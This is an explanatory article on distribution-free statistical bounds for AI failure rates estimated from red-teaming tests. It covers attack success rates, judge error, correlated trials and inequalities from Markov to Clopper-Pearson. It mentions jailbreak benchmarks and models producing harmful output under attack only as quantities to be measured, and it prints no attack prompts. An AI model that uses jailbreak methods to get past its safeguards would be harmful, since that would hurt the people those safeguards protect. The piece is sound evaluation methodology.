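# Distribution-free bounds on AI failure rates from correlated red-teaming trials

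## What does a red-teaming test measure, and what is a distribution-free bound?

Red-teaming means testing an AI model by attacking it. People, or other AI models working for them, send inputs meant to draw out behaviour the developer wants to prevent, such as help with a violent crime, and record whether the model produces it. Testers traditionally used it to find examples of weak points. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that testers increasingly use it to produce numbers as well, often an attack success rate, which is the fraction of attacks that succeeded.

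A red-teaming test tries a finite number of attacks, which leaves open how often the system would fail on the others. Distribution-free inequalities, of which Chebyshev's is the best known, limit how often a random quantity can fall far from its average, whatever the shape of its distribution. Red-teamers can use them to calculate an upper bound on the failure rate from the number of failures they observe. How low that bound can be depends on what the test measured and how many of the attempts provided separate evidence.

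### Trials and their scores

As a running example, suppose a tester picks 20 harmful goals (things an attacker might want from the model) and 5 strategies (general methods of attack that work with many goals). Combining each goal with each strategy gives 100 prompts, where a prompt is one fixed input to the model. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can bring a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. The tester therefore sends each prompt 10 times. Each attempt is a trial, which scores 1 if the model fails (produces the harmful behaviour) and 0 if it does not. With K = 100 prompts and m = 10 samples per prompt, there are n = Km = 1,000 trials. Suppose all 1,000 score 0, which is called a clean result.

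Real tests have much the same structure. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) took 264 harmful prompts, 24 in each of 11 hazard categories, and transformed them with known jailbreaks (methods of getting round a model's safeguards). They sent both versions to eight models. Their unit is a single prompt with its single response. The attack success rate is the number of violating responses divided by the number of responses evaluated. Across all eight models, it was 18.65% for the transformed prompts and 11.08% for the originals.

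The judge that scores each response may be a person, a rule that searches for refusal phrases, or another language model with written instructions. Maple and colleagues found no standard definition of success in the attack literature. In some studies the model only has to avoid an explicit refusal, while in others it has to deliver what the attacker asked for. This choice can greatly change the measured success rate. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran one attack method on 50 requests and three models. A keyword rule counted 144 successes in those 150 cases (96.0%), while a language model with a stricter rubric counted 4 (2.7%). When the researchers read one model's 50 final responses, they found that 31 merely gave the request back without answering it.

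Even a judge with a clear rubric makes mistakes. The automated judge in the MLCommons benchmark passed 16.4% of violating responses as harmless and flagged 37.9% of harmless ones. Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula that connects such errors to the result. If α is the true failure rate, the expected observed rate is

(share of real failures caught) × α + (share of harmless responses flagged) × (1 − α).

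With the MLCommons error rates, this rate can never fall below 37.9%, yet the observed rate under attack was 18.65%. The error rates from the calibration set evidently do not carry over to the whole benchmark, and Maple and colleagues warn that judge error may vary across attacks, hazards and models. Only missed failures matter for a clean result. If a judge catches 83.6% of real failures, the true rate could be up to 1/0.836, or about 1.2, times the rate of flagged failures. This correction is modest, provided the judge catches rare failures at least as reliably as the ones used to calibrate it.

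### One mean, two very different models

Behind the scores stands a probability that no single trial reveals. The per-prompt failure rate, P, is the probability that a fresh response to one given prompt is a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call it the elicitation probability, and they found that for many prompts it is small without being zero. P differs from prompt to prompt, so a test may aim at any of several features of its distribution:

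- The mean failure rate, μ, is the average of P over the population of prompts that the test represents.
- The tail share, T(τ), is the share of prompts in that population with P at or above a threshold τ.
- The best-of-N success rate is the probability that at least one of N attempts on the same prompt or goal succeeds. For one prompt with independent responses it equals 1 − (1 − P)^N.

Two populations of prompts can have the same mean failure rate even if their failures are distributed very differently. For example, every prompt in one hypothetical population might fail 1% of the time, while in another, 1% of prompts always fail and the rest never do.

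| | Every prompt fails 1% of the time | 1% of prompts always fail |
|---|---|---|
| Mean failure rate μ | 1% | 1% |
| Tail share at τ = 50% | 0% | 1% |
| Best-of-10 success rate, random prompt | 9.6% | 1% |
| Best-of-100 success rate, random prompt | 63.4% | 1% |
| Chance of a clean result with 100 random prompts, 10 samples each | 0.004% | 36.6% |

Which model is safer depends on the attacker. Someone who keeps resending one prompt will probably break the first model within 100 attempts, whatever the prompt. Resending a prompt doesn't help against the second model, but anyone who finds one of the bad prompts can make the model fail every time. An attacker who tries 100 different random prompts once each has a 63.4% chance of at least one success against either model, because with a fresh prompt every time the chance depends only on the mean. Jones and colleagues call the share of prompts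 with P above a threshold "behavior frequency", the highest P among the prompts sent "worst-query risk", and the chance of any failure when each prompt gets one response "aggregate risk".

The last row of the table matters most for a clean test. A thousand trials without a failure nearly rule out the first population but are unremarkable in the second, even though μ is 1% in both. If the tester had sent each of the 100 prompts only once, a clean result would have had a 36.6% chance in both populations. The nine extra clean samples per prompt therefore add strong evidence against the first population but none against the second.

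Chouldechova and colleagues measured a similar contrast. They took 100 harmful prompts and drew 49 responses to each one under each of 49 settings of the model's random sampling. The average success rate of a single response stayed near 20% under most settings, but the rate of at least one success in 49 rose with the randomness of the output, because more prompts moved from a P of practically zero to a P slightly above it.

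### What the label "attack success rate" covers

Published studies use one label for several of these quantities. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a paper that declared one attack method superior to another because their success rates were 89% and 31%. The experimenters drew one response per prompt for the 31% figure. For the 89% figure, they drew 392 responses per prompt and, in effect, counted a prompt as broken if any of them succeeded. An attack that succeeds on a prompt 1% of the time would succeed at least once in 392 attempts with probability 98%, so the two percentages measure different things and their difference shows little about which method is stronger.

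They also list studies that report the chance that a single response fails, and others that report the chance that at least one of K responses does. A third group reports the success rate of the single strategy that did best across all prompts. Some of these studies measure that rate on new prompts, and others on the prompts that helped select the strategy, which overstates the strategy's success. Chouldechova and colleagues describe attack success rates as fractions of goals, as does the formula in Nguyen and colleagues, while Maple and colleagues divide by the number of responses.

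The reported failure rate can depend heavily on the choice of denominator. If exactly one trial in the running example had failed, the tester could truthfully report 1 failure in 1,000 responses (0.1%), 1 in 100 prompts (1%) or 1 in 20 goals (5%). *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) points to the same ambiguity in Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. The card reports harmful output on 4 of 328 prompts, but Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card does not give the number of harmful responses. Readers can therefore calculate the rate per prompt but not the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience.

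When a test finds no failures, the observed failure rate is zero whichever denominator is used, but the upper bound on the true rate still depends on the denominator.

### What an upper confidence bound means

An observed failure rate of zero is a poor estimate of the true rate, because a finite test can easily miss rare failures. An upper confidence bound is a number calculated from the data by a method that gives at least the true rate in a stated share of repeated tests. That share is usually 95%, which leaves an error probability δ of 0.05. In Kaur's example, 520 independent trials with no failures give a 95% upper bound of 0.57%, or about one failure in 174 trials. If the true rate were 0.57%, about 5% of such tests would find no failures, and at any higher rate fewer would. A tester who reports "at most 0.57%" whenever a test of this size finds no failures will therefore be wrong at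 most 5% of the time.

The 95% describes how often the rule gives a correct bound over many tests. The model's failure rate is fixed, while the bound changes from test to test. The 95% is therefore not the probability that the model is safe, or that its failure rate is below 0.57%. Those probabilities also depend on how likely various rates seemed before the test. Kaur's figures illustrate the difference. Suppose two candidate rates, 0.1% and 0.05%, seemed equally likely beforehand. A clean run of 520 trials supports the 95% bound, but it only multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.77, which lowers its probability from 50% to about 44%.

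The bound limits the failure rate, but whether that rate is tolerable depends on the harm. A rate of 0.57% would mean about 5,700 failures in a million attempts. The bound also applies to the mean rate across prompts, so one prompt in 200 could still fail every time. If a developer computes a separate 95% bound for each of 20 hazard categories, one of those bounds may well be too low.

### What "distribution-free" leaves out, and what it keeps

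To say more about P than its mean, analysts often assume a shape for its distribution across prompts. A common choice is the beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1. But a clean test has no failures to check the curve against, least of all at the high end, where the dangerous prompts are. A distribution-free bound doesn't assume a particular curve. It holds for every distribution in a very broad class, such as all distributions on 0 to 1, and that class includes both populations in the table and anything in between. The bound is looser than one based on an assumed curve because it has to be high enough for the least favourable distribution in the class.

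Such caution makes little difference for a single 0-or-1 trial, because μ completely determines that trial's distribution. The shape of P starts to matter when several trials share a prompt, as the two clean-result probabilities in the table showed.

A distribution-free bound still requires the outcomes to be bounded or at least to have a finite variance. Scores of 0 and 1 meet this condition, but a measure of damage with no upper limit might not. If one trial in 100,000 caused a loss of a million dollars, the average loss would be $10 per trial, and a run of 1,000 trials would include no such loss 99% of the time. A larger loss would raise the average, without limit, but would not change the results of a run in which it never occurred.

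The tester must also draw the trials from a defined population. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, argue for making such assumptions explicit. *New Report*, a summary of their work by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Confidence intervals for the wider universe are larger because the choice of questions adds uncertainty. Maple and colleagues, for example, chose their 264 red-teaming prompts by automated screening followed by human selection, and they state that the set is not a random sample of each hazard. Their results describe those prompts, but any claim about hazards in general needs a further argument. Kaur points out that without some assumption linking the test prompts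 to the prompts a deployed model will receive, a test with no failures puts no upper limit on the failure rate in deployment, because the failures could all come from prompts that the test almost never includes.

The remaining assumption concerns dependence between trials, and it determines how much we can conclude from the running example. A tester who sends a single prompt 1,000 times learns a lot about that prompt but almost nothing about other prompts. Kaur applies the same reasoning to an expert who makes a hundred attempts, each informed by the last. Because the attempts are not independent, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial for statistical purposes. Any bound therefore needs an assumption about how the trials depend on each other, even if that assumption is only a worst case.

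In the running example, 10 of the 1,000 trials share each prompt, 50 share each goal and 200 share each strategy. If all the trials were nevertheless independent, the arithmetic behind Kaur's 0.57% would give an upper bound of 0.30% on the mean failure rate. If the 50 trials on each goal always had the same result, and the goals were a random draw, the test would amount to 20 independent observations and the bound would be 13.9%. The correct bound presumably lies between these two figures and depends on the intra-cluster correlation, which measures how strongly trials in the same group tend to agree. This correlation can't be estimated from a test with no failures, because all 1,000 scores are identical.

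## What do Markov's, Chebyshev's and Cantelli's inequalities guarantee about a failure rate?

The figures of 0.30% and 13.9% in the running example rest on opposite assumptions about how the trials depend on each other. Three classical inequalities require less detailed assumptions. Markov's inequality uses only an average. Chebyshev's and Cantelli's also use the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. A tester can calculate the variance of an observed failure rate for any correlation between trials that they are willing to assume.

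### Markov's inequality

Take a quantity X that is never negative, with mean E[X]. Markov's inequality limits how often X can reach a given level a:

Pr(X ≥ a) ≤ E[X] / a

*Enhancing Markov and Chebyshev's inequalities* (2023) gives the usual proof, which defines a second quantity that equals a when X is at least a, and 0 otherwise. This quantity never exceeds X, so its mean can't exceed E[X]. Its mean is a × Pr(X ≥ a), and dividing by a gives the inequality.

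The proof of Markov's inequality leaves out what X contributes to the mean when it is below a, and any excess when it is above a. If X is always 0 or a, both are zero and the inequality is exact. In an example from *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023), X is 0 or 2 with probability one half each. Its mean is 1, so the inequality gives an upper bound of one half on the probability that X reaches 2, which equals the actual probability. No tighter bound is possible from the mean alone.

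Wu, Jang and colleagues (2018) applied Markov's inequality to image classifiers in *Reinforcing Adversarial Robustness using Model Confidence Induced by Adversarial Training*. They studied a training method that keeps the classifier's average loss (its penalty for errors) low on the worst slightly altered version of each image. With a common loss function, a wrong label given with at least 90% confidence produces a loss of at least −ln 0.1, or 2.30. If the average worst-case loss is 0.1, then at most 0.1/2.30, or 4.3%, of images can have an altered version that the classifier mislabels with that much confidence.

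Markov's inequality gives only a weak upper bound on the failure rate when a red-teaming test finds no failures. Let p̂ be the observed failure rate. Its mean over repeated tests is the true failure rate μ if the tester draws the trials from the intended population. The share of trials that don't fail, 1 − p̂, then has mean 1 − μ, so the chance that this share reaches 100% is at most 1 − μ. This limit falls below 5% only when μ is above 95%, so the 95% upper confidence bound on μ is 95%. The bound holds however the trials depend on each other, even if they all fail together or not at all. A tighter bound requires information about how much p̂ varies around μ.

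### Chebyshev's inequality

The variance σ² of the observed rate supplies that information. The squared distance (p̂ − μ)² is never negative and has mean σ². Applying Markov's inequality to it, with d² as the level, gives Chebyshev's inequality:

Pr(|p̂ − μ| ≥ d) ≤ σ² / d²

The same argument works for any quantity with a finite variance. *A simple proof for the multivariate Chebyshev inequality* (2013) uses it in a slightly different form, first dividing the squared distance by σ².

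*Chebyshev’s inequality and ‘UCL’* (2018) finds the worst case by fixing the probability p of landing at least d from the mean μ, then minimising the variance σ². Moving every value farther than d from the mean in to exactly d reduces the variance, and so does moving every closer value to the mean. That leaves three points, μ − d, μ and μ + d. If the outer points have probability p/2 each, the variance is pd², so p = σ²/d², the maximum that Chebyshev's inequality allows.

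Assuming that the distribution has a single peak would rule out this worst case. *The Three Sigma Rule* (Pukelsheim, 1994) proves that if a distribution has a density curve with a single peak, less than 5% of it lies more than three standard deviations from the mean (a standard deviation is the square root of the variance). Without that assumption, Chebyshev's inequality, which the paper credits to Bienaymé (1853) and Chebyshev (1867), allows up to 11.1%. Assuming a single peak would be risky for clustered trials, because a test might happen to include a bad goal and record many failures, or miss it and record none.

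### Cantelli's one-sided form

An upper bound on μ goes wrong only when the observed rate is too low. Chebyshev's inequality also covers tests in which it is too high, which makes it looser than necessary for this purpose. Cantelli's inequality covers one side only:

Pr(μ − p̂ ≥ d) ≤ σ² / (σ² + d²)

To prove it, write Y = μ − p̂, which has mean 0 and variance σ². For any t ≥ 0, Y can be at least d only if (Y + t)² is at least (d + t)². The mean of (Y + t)² is σ² + t², so Markov's inequality gives

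Pr(Y ≥ d) ≤ (σ² + t²) / (d + t)².

The right-hand side is smallest at t = σ²/d, where it equals σ²/(σ² + d²).

Suppose p̂ equals μ − d with probability σ²/(σ² + d²), and μ + σ²/d otherwise. This two-point distribution has mean μ and variance σ² and reaches Cantelli's limit exactly, so no bound that uses only the mean and the variance can be lower.

### What 1,000 trials give

A score of 0 or 1 equals its own square, so a single trial has variance μ − μ², or μ(1 − μ). This is largest at μ = 1/2, where it equals 1/4. When trials are uncorrelated, the variance of their average is the variance of one trial divided by n. The variance of p̂ is therefore at most 1/(4n), and the tester needs no outside knowledge to use Chebyshev's inequality. Setting 1/(4nd²) equal to δ gives a margin of

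d = 1 / (2√(nδ)).

With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 7.1 percentage points. A clean result would then put μ below 7.1%.

Wu and colleagues used this version in their experiment. They drew 300 test images at random and searched for altered versions that a classifier would mislabel with at least 90% confidence. The search succeeded for 26 images with a classifier specially trained to resist such alterations, and for 277 with an ordinarily trained one. Using a margin of 10 percentage points, they concluded with 90% statistical confidence that the true rate was at most 18.7% for the specially trained classifier and at least 82.3% for the ordinary one. The search may have missed some alterations, so the 18.7% limits only how often such a search succeeds, and the share of images that have such an alteration could be higher. The 82.3% is still a valid lower bound on that share, because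 missed alterations could only raise it.

A variance of 1/4 is far too pessimistic when failures are rare. If μ is 1%, one trial has a variance of 0.0099, about 25 times smaller. The tester doesn't know μ, but can check each candidate value against the variance that it implies. For a clean result, p̂ is 0 and the distance d is μ itself. Putting σ² = μ(1 − μ)/n into Cantelli's inequality gives

Pr(clean result) ≤ (1 − μ) / (1 + (n − 1)μ).

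This limit falls as μ rises, and it reaches 5% at

μ = 19 / (n + 19).

Any failure rate above the 95% upper bound would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. For 1,000 uncorrelated trials, the bound is 19/1,019, or 1.86%.

If some trials fail, the tester looks for the largest μ that satisfies (μ − p̂)² ≤ 19μ(1 − μ)/n. With k = 19/n, the solution is

μ = [2p̂ + k + √(k² + 4k p̂(1 − p̂))] / (2 + 2k).

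Ten failures in 1,000 trials give an observed rate of 1% and an upper bound of about 3.6%. The rule has the required 95% reliability because its bound is too low only when the observed rate p̂ falls so far below the true rate μ that, by Cantelli's inequality, this happens in at most 5% of tests.

| 95% upper bound on μ, 1,000 uncorrelated trials | No failures | 10 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Chebyshev, variance of one trial set to 1/4 | 7.1% | 8.1% |
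| Cantelli, variance of one trial set to 1/4 | 6.9% | 7.9% |
| Chebyshev, variance μ(1 − μ) | 2.0% | 3.7% |
| Cantelli, variance μ(1 − μ) | 1.9% | 3.6% |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from replacing the variance bound of 1/4 with μ(1 − μ), and very little from switching to a one-sided inequality. The advantage grows with the size of the test, because the margin based on 1/4 shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, while the bound for a test with no failures shrinks almost in proportion to 1/n. Getting the bound down to 1% takes 1,881 trials without a failure using Cantelli's inequality and μ(1 − μ), compared with 50,000 using Chebyshev's inequality and 1/4. For the specially trained classifier in the image experiment, the same change lowers the 90% upper bound from 18.7% to 14.8%.

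### Uncorrelated trials need not be independent

The calculation used the trials' joint behaviour only to find the variance of their average, which depends on nothing more complicated than how pairs of trials vary together. Two uncorrelated 0-or-1 trials are also independent of each other, but a set of trials can be dependent as a whole even if every pair in it is independent.

For 361 trials that each fail 5% of the time and are independent in pairs, Cantelli's inequality limits the probability of a clean result to 19/380, or 5%. A test can reach this limit. Suppose that 5% of such tests produce no failures and the other 95% produce exactly 19 failures in random positions. Each trial then fails with probability 0.95 × 19/361, or 5%. Any two trials both fail with probability 0.95 × (19/361) × (18/360), or 0.25%, which is 5% of 5%, so every pair is independent. If all 361 trials were independent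 together, a model with a 5% failure rate would pass the whole test about once in 110 million attempts.

There is no obvious reason why a language model would fail either exactly 19 times or not at all, so for trials that really are uncorrelated the bound is probably much higher than it needs to be. Zero correlation alone doesn't justify lowering it, though. With 1,000 trials the worst case would need 19.6 failures, which is impossible, but allowing for whole numbers lowers the bound by only about 0.02 percentage points.

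Whether the 1,000 trials in the running example are uncorrelated depends on what the tester wants to know. If it is how often the model fails on these 100 prompts, and each response comes from a separate run, the trials are independent. Differences between the prompts' failure rates can only reduce the variance, because the average of P(1 − P) over the prompts is never more than μ(1 − μ). The 1.86% bound therefore holds for the average failure rate over those 100 prompts. If the tester also cares about other prompts, the ten responses to each prompt are correlated because they share that prompt's failure rate.

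A known correlation fits into the same formula. If the average correlation over all pairs of trials is r, the variance of p̂ is

[μ(1 − μ)/n] × [1 + (n − 1)r].

The second factor, D, is the design effect when the correlation comes from clusters. The upper bound for a clean result becomes 19D/(n + 19D). With 1,000 trials, even an average correlation of 0.001 makes D about 2 and raises the bound from 1.86% to 3.7%. Such a small correlation matters because 1,000 trials form almost half a million pairs. Negative correlations lower the bound. If a tester draws prompts without replacement from a finite list and sends each one once, the scores are slightly negatively correlated, so the ordinary bound is somewhat higher than necessary.

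### The cost of high confidence

The margin is 1/(2√(nδ)), so reducing the error probability δ by a factor of 100 makes it ten times as wide. With 1,000 trials, the margin is 7.1 points at 95% confidence, 15.8 points at 99% and 50 points at 99.9%.

For a clean result, the bound based on μ(1 − μ) starts much lower but rises faster as confidence increases. It equals (1 − δ)/(1 + (n − 1)δ), which is close to 1/(nδ) for a large test. The bound is 1.86% at 95% confidence, 9.0% at 99% and 50% at 99.9%. It rises steeply because a higher candidate μ also implies a higher variance, which makes a clean result easier to explain as chance. With fully independent trials, the exact binomial bound would rise only from 0.30% to 0.69% between 95% and 99.9% confidence.

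The bounds get looser when a developer wants many of them to hold at once. Suppose there are 20 hazard categories, each with 1,000 uncorrelated trials and no failures, and the developer wants 95% confidence that all 20 bounds are correct. Dividing the 5% error probability equally leaves 0.25% for each category, and the upper bound on each failure rate rises to 28.5%.

### When the variance has to be estimated

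A variance estimated from the test itself is useless when the result is clean, because the scores are identical, so their sample variance and the calculated margin are both zero. *Chebyshev's inequality and 'UCL'* describes a similar problem in environmental monitoring, where some analysts put an estimated variance into Chebyshev's inequality to get an upper limit for average pollution. The estimate is unreliable precisely when they need a cautious limit, because the samples may have missed the worst part of the distribution.

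Using μ(1 − μ) as the variance avoids the problem for 0-or-1 scores and also works for graded ones. If a judge rates each response anywhere from 0 (harmless) to 1 (the worst harm), the square of a score is never more than the score, so the variance is at most μ(1 − μ). A thousand uncorrelated ratings of 0 therefore limit the average rating to at most 1.86%.

Saw, Yang and Mo (1984) found a version of Chebyshev's inequality that uses only the mean and standard deviation of the sample. Stellato, Van Parys and Goulart (2015), in *Multivariate Chebyshev Inequality with Estimated Mean and Variance*, state it as follows. Take N independent observations from one distribution, with sample mean x̄ and sample standard deviation s. The probability that the next observation lies at least λs from x̄ is at most

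[1/(N + 1)] × ⌊(N + 1)(N² − 1 + Nλ²) / (N²λ²)⌋,

where the brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down.

The proof relies on counting. Among any N + 1 numbers, at most (N + 1)/k² can be k or more standard deviations from their mean. The new observation is equally likely to be any of the N + 1, so its chance of being that far from the mean is at most 1/k². The remaining algebra restates this bound using the mean and standard deviation of the first N numbers.

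Estimating the variance instead of knowing it widens the Chebyshev interval only slightly. To cover the next observation with 95% probability, Chebyshev's inequality needs a distance of 4.47 true standard deviations from the mean. The version that uses estimates needs about 4.50 sample standard deviations with N = 100 observations, and 4.70 with N = 20. With fewer than 19 observations, it can't guarantee 95% coverage at any distance, because its bound on the probability of falling outside the interval never drops below 1/(N + 1).

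However, this result concerns the next observation and does not bound the population mean. It holds even for distributions with no finite mean. A tester could use it to judge whether a new response was unusually harmful, but after a clean result s is zero and the formula cannot be used even for that. For the mean itself, *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) describes a method by Austern and Mackey (2022), which builds a confidence interval for the variance and then computes the known-variance bound over that whole interval. The method requires bounded outcomes.

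### When harm has no upper limit

*The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* (Bahadur and Savage, 1956) showed that this requirement is unavoidable. According to the summary in *Finite sample nonparametric inference and large sample efficiency* (Romano and Wolf, 2000), no method can give a bounded confidence interval for the mean without some restriction on the distribution. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) contains a short proof for outcomes that are unbounded in both directions. The half of the proof that concerns upper bounds also applies to losses, which can't be negative.

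Suppose a rule gave a correct 95% upper bound on the mean loss for every distribution with a finite mean. For any such distribution and any y above its mean, we can make a second distribution by replacing each loss, with a tiny probability ε, with one so large that the new mean is exactly y. Because the rule is correct for the second distribution, its bound must be at least y in at least 95% of tests there. But a test with n trials contains no replaced loss with probability at least 1 − nε, and without one it looks just like a test of the original distribution. The bound must therefore also be at least y in at least 95% − nε of tests of the original distribution. Since ε can be as small as we like and y as large as we like, the bound must be infinite in at least 95% of tests.

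The same is true of the earlier example of a loss that occurs in one trial in 100,000. A run of 1,000 trials usually doesn't include it, so any finite bound a tester reports after such a run would be too low if the loss were large enough.

Longer testing doesn't solve the problem. The original general form of the theorem, set out in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (Chen, 2023), also covers testers who decide after each observation whether to continue. Assuming a finite variance doesn't help either, because the changed distribution in the proof can have a finite but very large variance. The tester needs a numerical upper bound on the variance.

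Lower bounds on the average loss are still possible when losses can't be negative. By Markov's inequality, the observed average reaches 20 times the true average in at most 5% of tests, however the trials are correlated. A tester who observes an average loss of $1,000 per trial can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the true average is at least $50. No finite number of trials can establish an upper bound on the true average if losses are unlimited.

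An upper bound on the average loss requires a cap on the loss from a single trial. If some outside fact, such as the balance of the only account the model can reach, caps each loss at $1 million, then observing no losses in 1,000 uncorrelated trials bounds the average at 1.86% of the cap, or about $18,600 per trial. The bound grows in proportion to the cap. Scoring each trial as 0 or 1 removes the need for a cap, but the resulting bound covers only how often failures occur, not how much each one loses.

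## How much tighter can the bound be when the trials are independent?

Cantelli's bound of 1.86% for 1,000 clean trials assumes only that the trials are uncorrelated, which still allows odd cases where failures come 19 at a time or not at all. Full independence rules out those cases and lowers the bound to 0.30%. Hoeffding's and Bernstein's inequalities give looser bounds than 0.30%, but they also work for graded scores.

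### From squares to exponentials

Chebyshev's inequality comes from applying Markov's inequality to a squared distance. Applying it to an exponential gives a much stronger result, provided the trials are independent. Let Y = μ − X be the amount by which one trial's score X falls short of the mean. The observed rate p̂ is at least d too low when the n values of Y add up to at least nd. For any t > 0, Markov's inequality gives

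Pr(Y₁ + … + Yₙ ≥ nd) ≤ E[exp(tY₁ + … + tYₙ)] / exp(tnd).

The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, and the mean of a product of independent quantities is the product of their means. If M(t) is the mean of exp(tY), known as the moment generating function, the right-hand side becomes

[M(t) / exp(td)]ⁿ.

For a suitable t, the quantity in brackets is less than 1, and each extra trial multiplies the bound by that quantity. Zero correlation would not be enough to justify this step, because the expected value of the exponential of a sum also depends on how three or more trials behave together.

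Hoeffding's inequality follows from a simple limit on M(t). The second derivative of ln M(t) is the variance of Y under a reweighted version of its distribution. Since Y stays within an interval of length 1, that variance is at most 1/4. Both ln M(t) and its slope are zero at t = 0, so integrating twice gives M(t) ≤ exp(t²/8). The best choice of t is then 4d, and

Pr(μ − p̂ ≥ d) ≤ exp(−2nd²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives a margin of √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), or 3.87 percentage points for 1,000 trials at 95% confidence.

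Bernstein's inequality also uses σ², here the variance of a single trial. Because Y is never larger than 1 in size, the averages of its cube and higher powers can't exceed σ². Putting that into the series for the exponential leads to

Pr(μ − p̂ ≥ d) ≤ exp(−nd² / (2σ² + 2d/3)).

As with Cantelli's inequality, the tester can check each candidate value of μ against the variance it implies, μ(1 − μ). A clean result then shows that μ is at most 0.79%.

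An "empirical" version uses the sample variance V instead. Its upper bound is

p̂ + √(2V ln(2/δ)/n) + 7 ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)).

After a clean test, V is zero, but the last term remains and gives a bound of 0.86%. That term allows for the chance that the sample variance is lower than the true variance.

### The exact bound and the rule of three

None of these inequalities is necessary for independent 0-or-1 trials, because the probability of a clean result has a simple formula, (1 − μ)ⁿ. It equals δ at

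μ = 1 − δ^(1/n),

which is 0.30% for 1,000 trials at 95% confidence. This is the zero-failure case of the Clopper–Pearson bound. If k trials fail, the bound is the value of μ at which k or fewer failures would have probability δ.

Since ln(0.05) is about −3, the 95% bound after n clean trials is close to 3/n. Kaur credits this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by the medical statisticians Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Statistical software often reports a two-sided 95% interval, which assigns half of the error probability to the lower end, so its upper end after 1,000 clean trials is 0.37%.

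| 95% upper bound on μ | 1,000 trials, no failures | 1,000 trials, 10 failures | Clean trials needed to bound μ at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 3.87% | 4.87% | 1.5 million |
| Cantelli, variance μ(1 − μ) | 1.86% | 3.6% | 19,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.86% | 2.7% | 8,600 |
| Bernstein, variance μ(1 − μ) | 0.79% | 2.3% | 8,000 |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 0.30% | 1.7% | 3,000 |

Hoeffding's inequality gives a looser bound here than Cantelli's, even though Hoeffding's assumes independence and Cantelli's doesn't. This is because Hoeffding's limit on M(t) allows for a variance of 1/4, which is far too high when failures are rare. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 1,000 clean trials would be 0.004%. Cantelli's inequality limits that chance to 9%, and Hoeffding's only to 82%.

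Hoeffding's inequality gives a tighter bound than Cantelli's in small tests and at high confidence. At 95% confidence, its bound is tighter when there are fewer than about 200 clean trials. At 99.9% confidence with 1,000 clean trials, its bound is 5.9%, compared with 50% from Cantelli's.

The exact bound also rises slowly with confidence, which helps when a tester needs many bounds to hold at once. *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) uses it to choose written instructions for a guardrail, a language model that blocks malicious requests. For each candidate set of instructions, the paper computes a Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the share of attacks that the guardrail misses, and discards the candidate if the bound is above a chosen target. With N candidates, each bound gets 1/N of the total error probability. In the earlier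 example of 20 hazard categories, this division raises the exact bound only to 0.60%, while it raises Cantelli's to 28.5%. The guarantee assumes that the test attacks are independent draws from the same distribution as future ones.

The Clopper–Pearson formula doesn't generally apply to graded scores between 0 and 1, and Bernstein's inequality is a reasonable choice for them. If every score is 0, though, the exact bound still works. A score can't exceed 1, so the mean μ is at most the probability of a score above 0, and the chance of a 0 is therefore at most 1 − μ per trial, as before.

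### Prompts with unequal failure rates

The formula (1 − μ)ⁿ assumes that every trial has the same failure rate, which is hardly realistic for a list of different prompts. For a clean result on a fixed list this turns out not to matter. Suppose two trials have failure rates a and b, with average μ. The chance that both are clean is

(1 − a)(1 − b) = (1 − μ)² − ((a − b)/2)².

Any difference between a and b lowers this chance. The same reasoning applies to every pair on a longer list, so for a given average, the chance of a clean result is highest when all the rates are equal. A test with unequal rates is no more likely to come out clean than the formula assumes, so the bound remains valid.

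In the running example, the upper bound on the average failure rate over the 100 listed prompts therefore falls from 1.86% to 0.30%. The bound for any individual prompt is much weaker, at 25.9% after ten clean responses.

### When the normal approximation fails

Many evaluations of language models report neither an exact bound nor any of these inequalities. They use the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results has an approximately normal (bell-shaped) distribution. The usual 95% interval is

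p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

After a clean test this interval runs from 0 to 0, as though the tester had proved that the model never fails.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don’t use the CLT in LLM evals*, tested such intervals on simulated data with known success rates. They drew 100 true success rates uniformly between 0 and 1. For each rate they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000 datasets. They computed intervals at 100 confidence levels from 80% to 99.5% and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate.

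The normal intervals contained the true value much less often than their stated confidence, especially in the smaller datasets. So did intervals from the bootstrap, which resamples the observed data (10,000 times in this study). The bootstrap doesn't work when a test finds no failures, because resampling a thousand zeros produces only zeros. Bayesian intervals and Wilson's older method came close to the stated confidence at every dataset size, while Clopper–Pearson intervals were wider than necessary.

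Bowyer and colleagues also simulated clusters of five related questions, with 10 to 300 questions in total. Only a Bayesian method that modelled the clusters had the right coverage at all sizes. The normal interval with the standard correction for clustering did not, and it too has zero width after a test with no failures.

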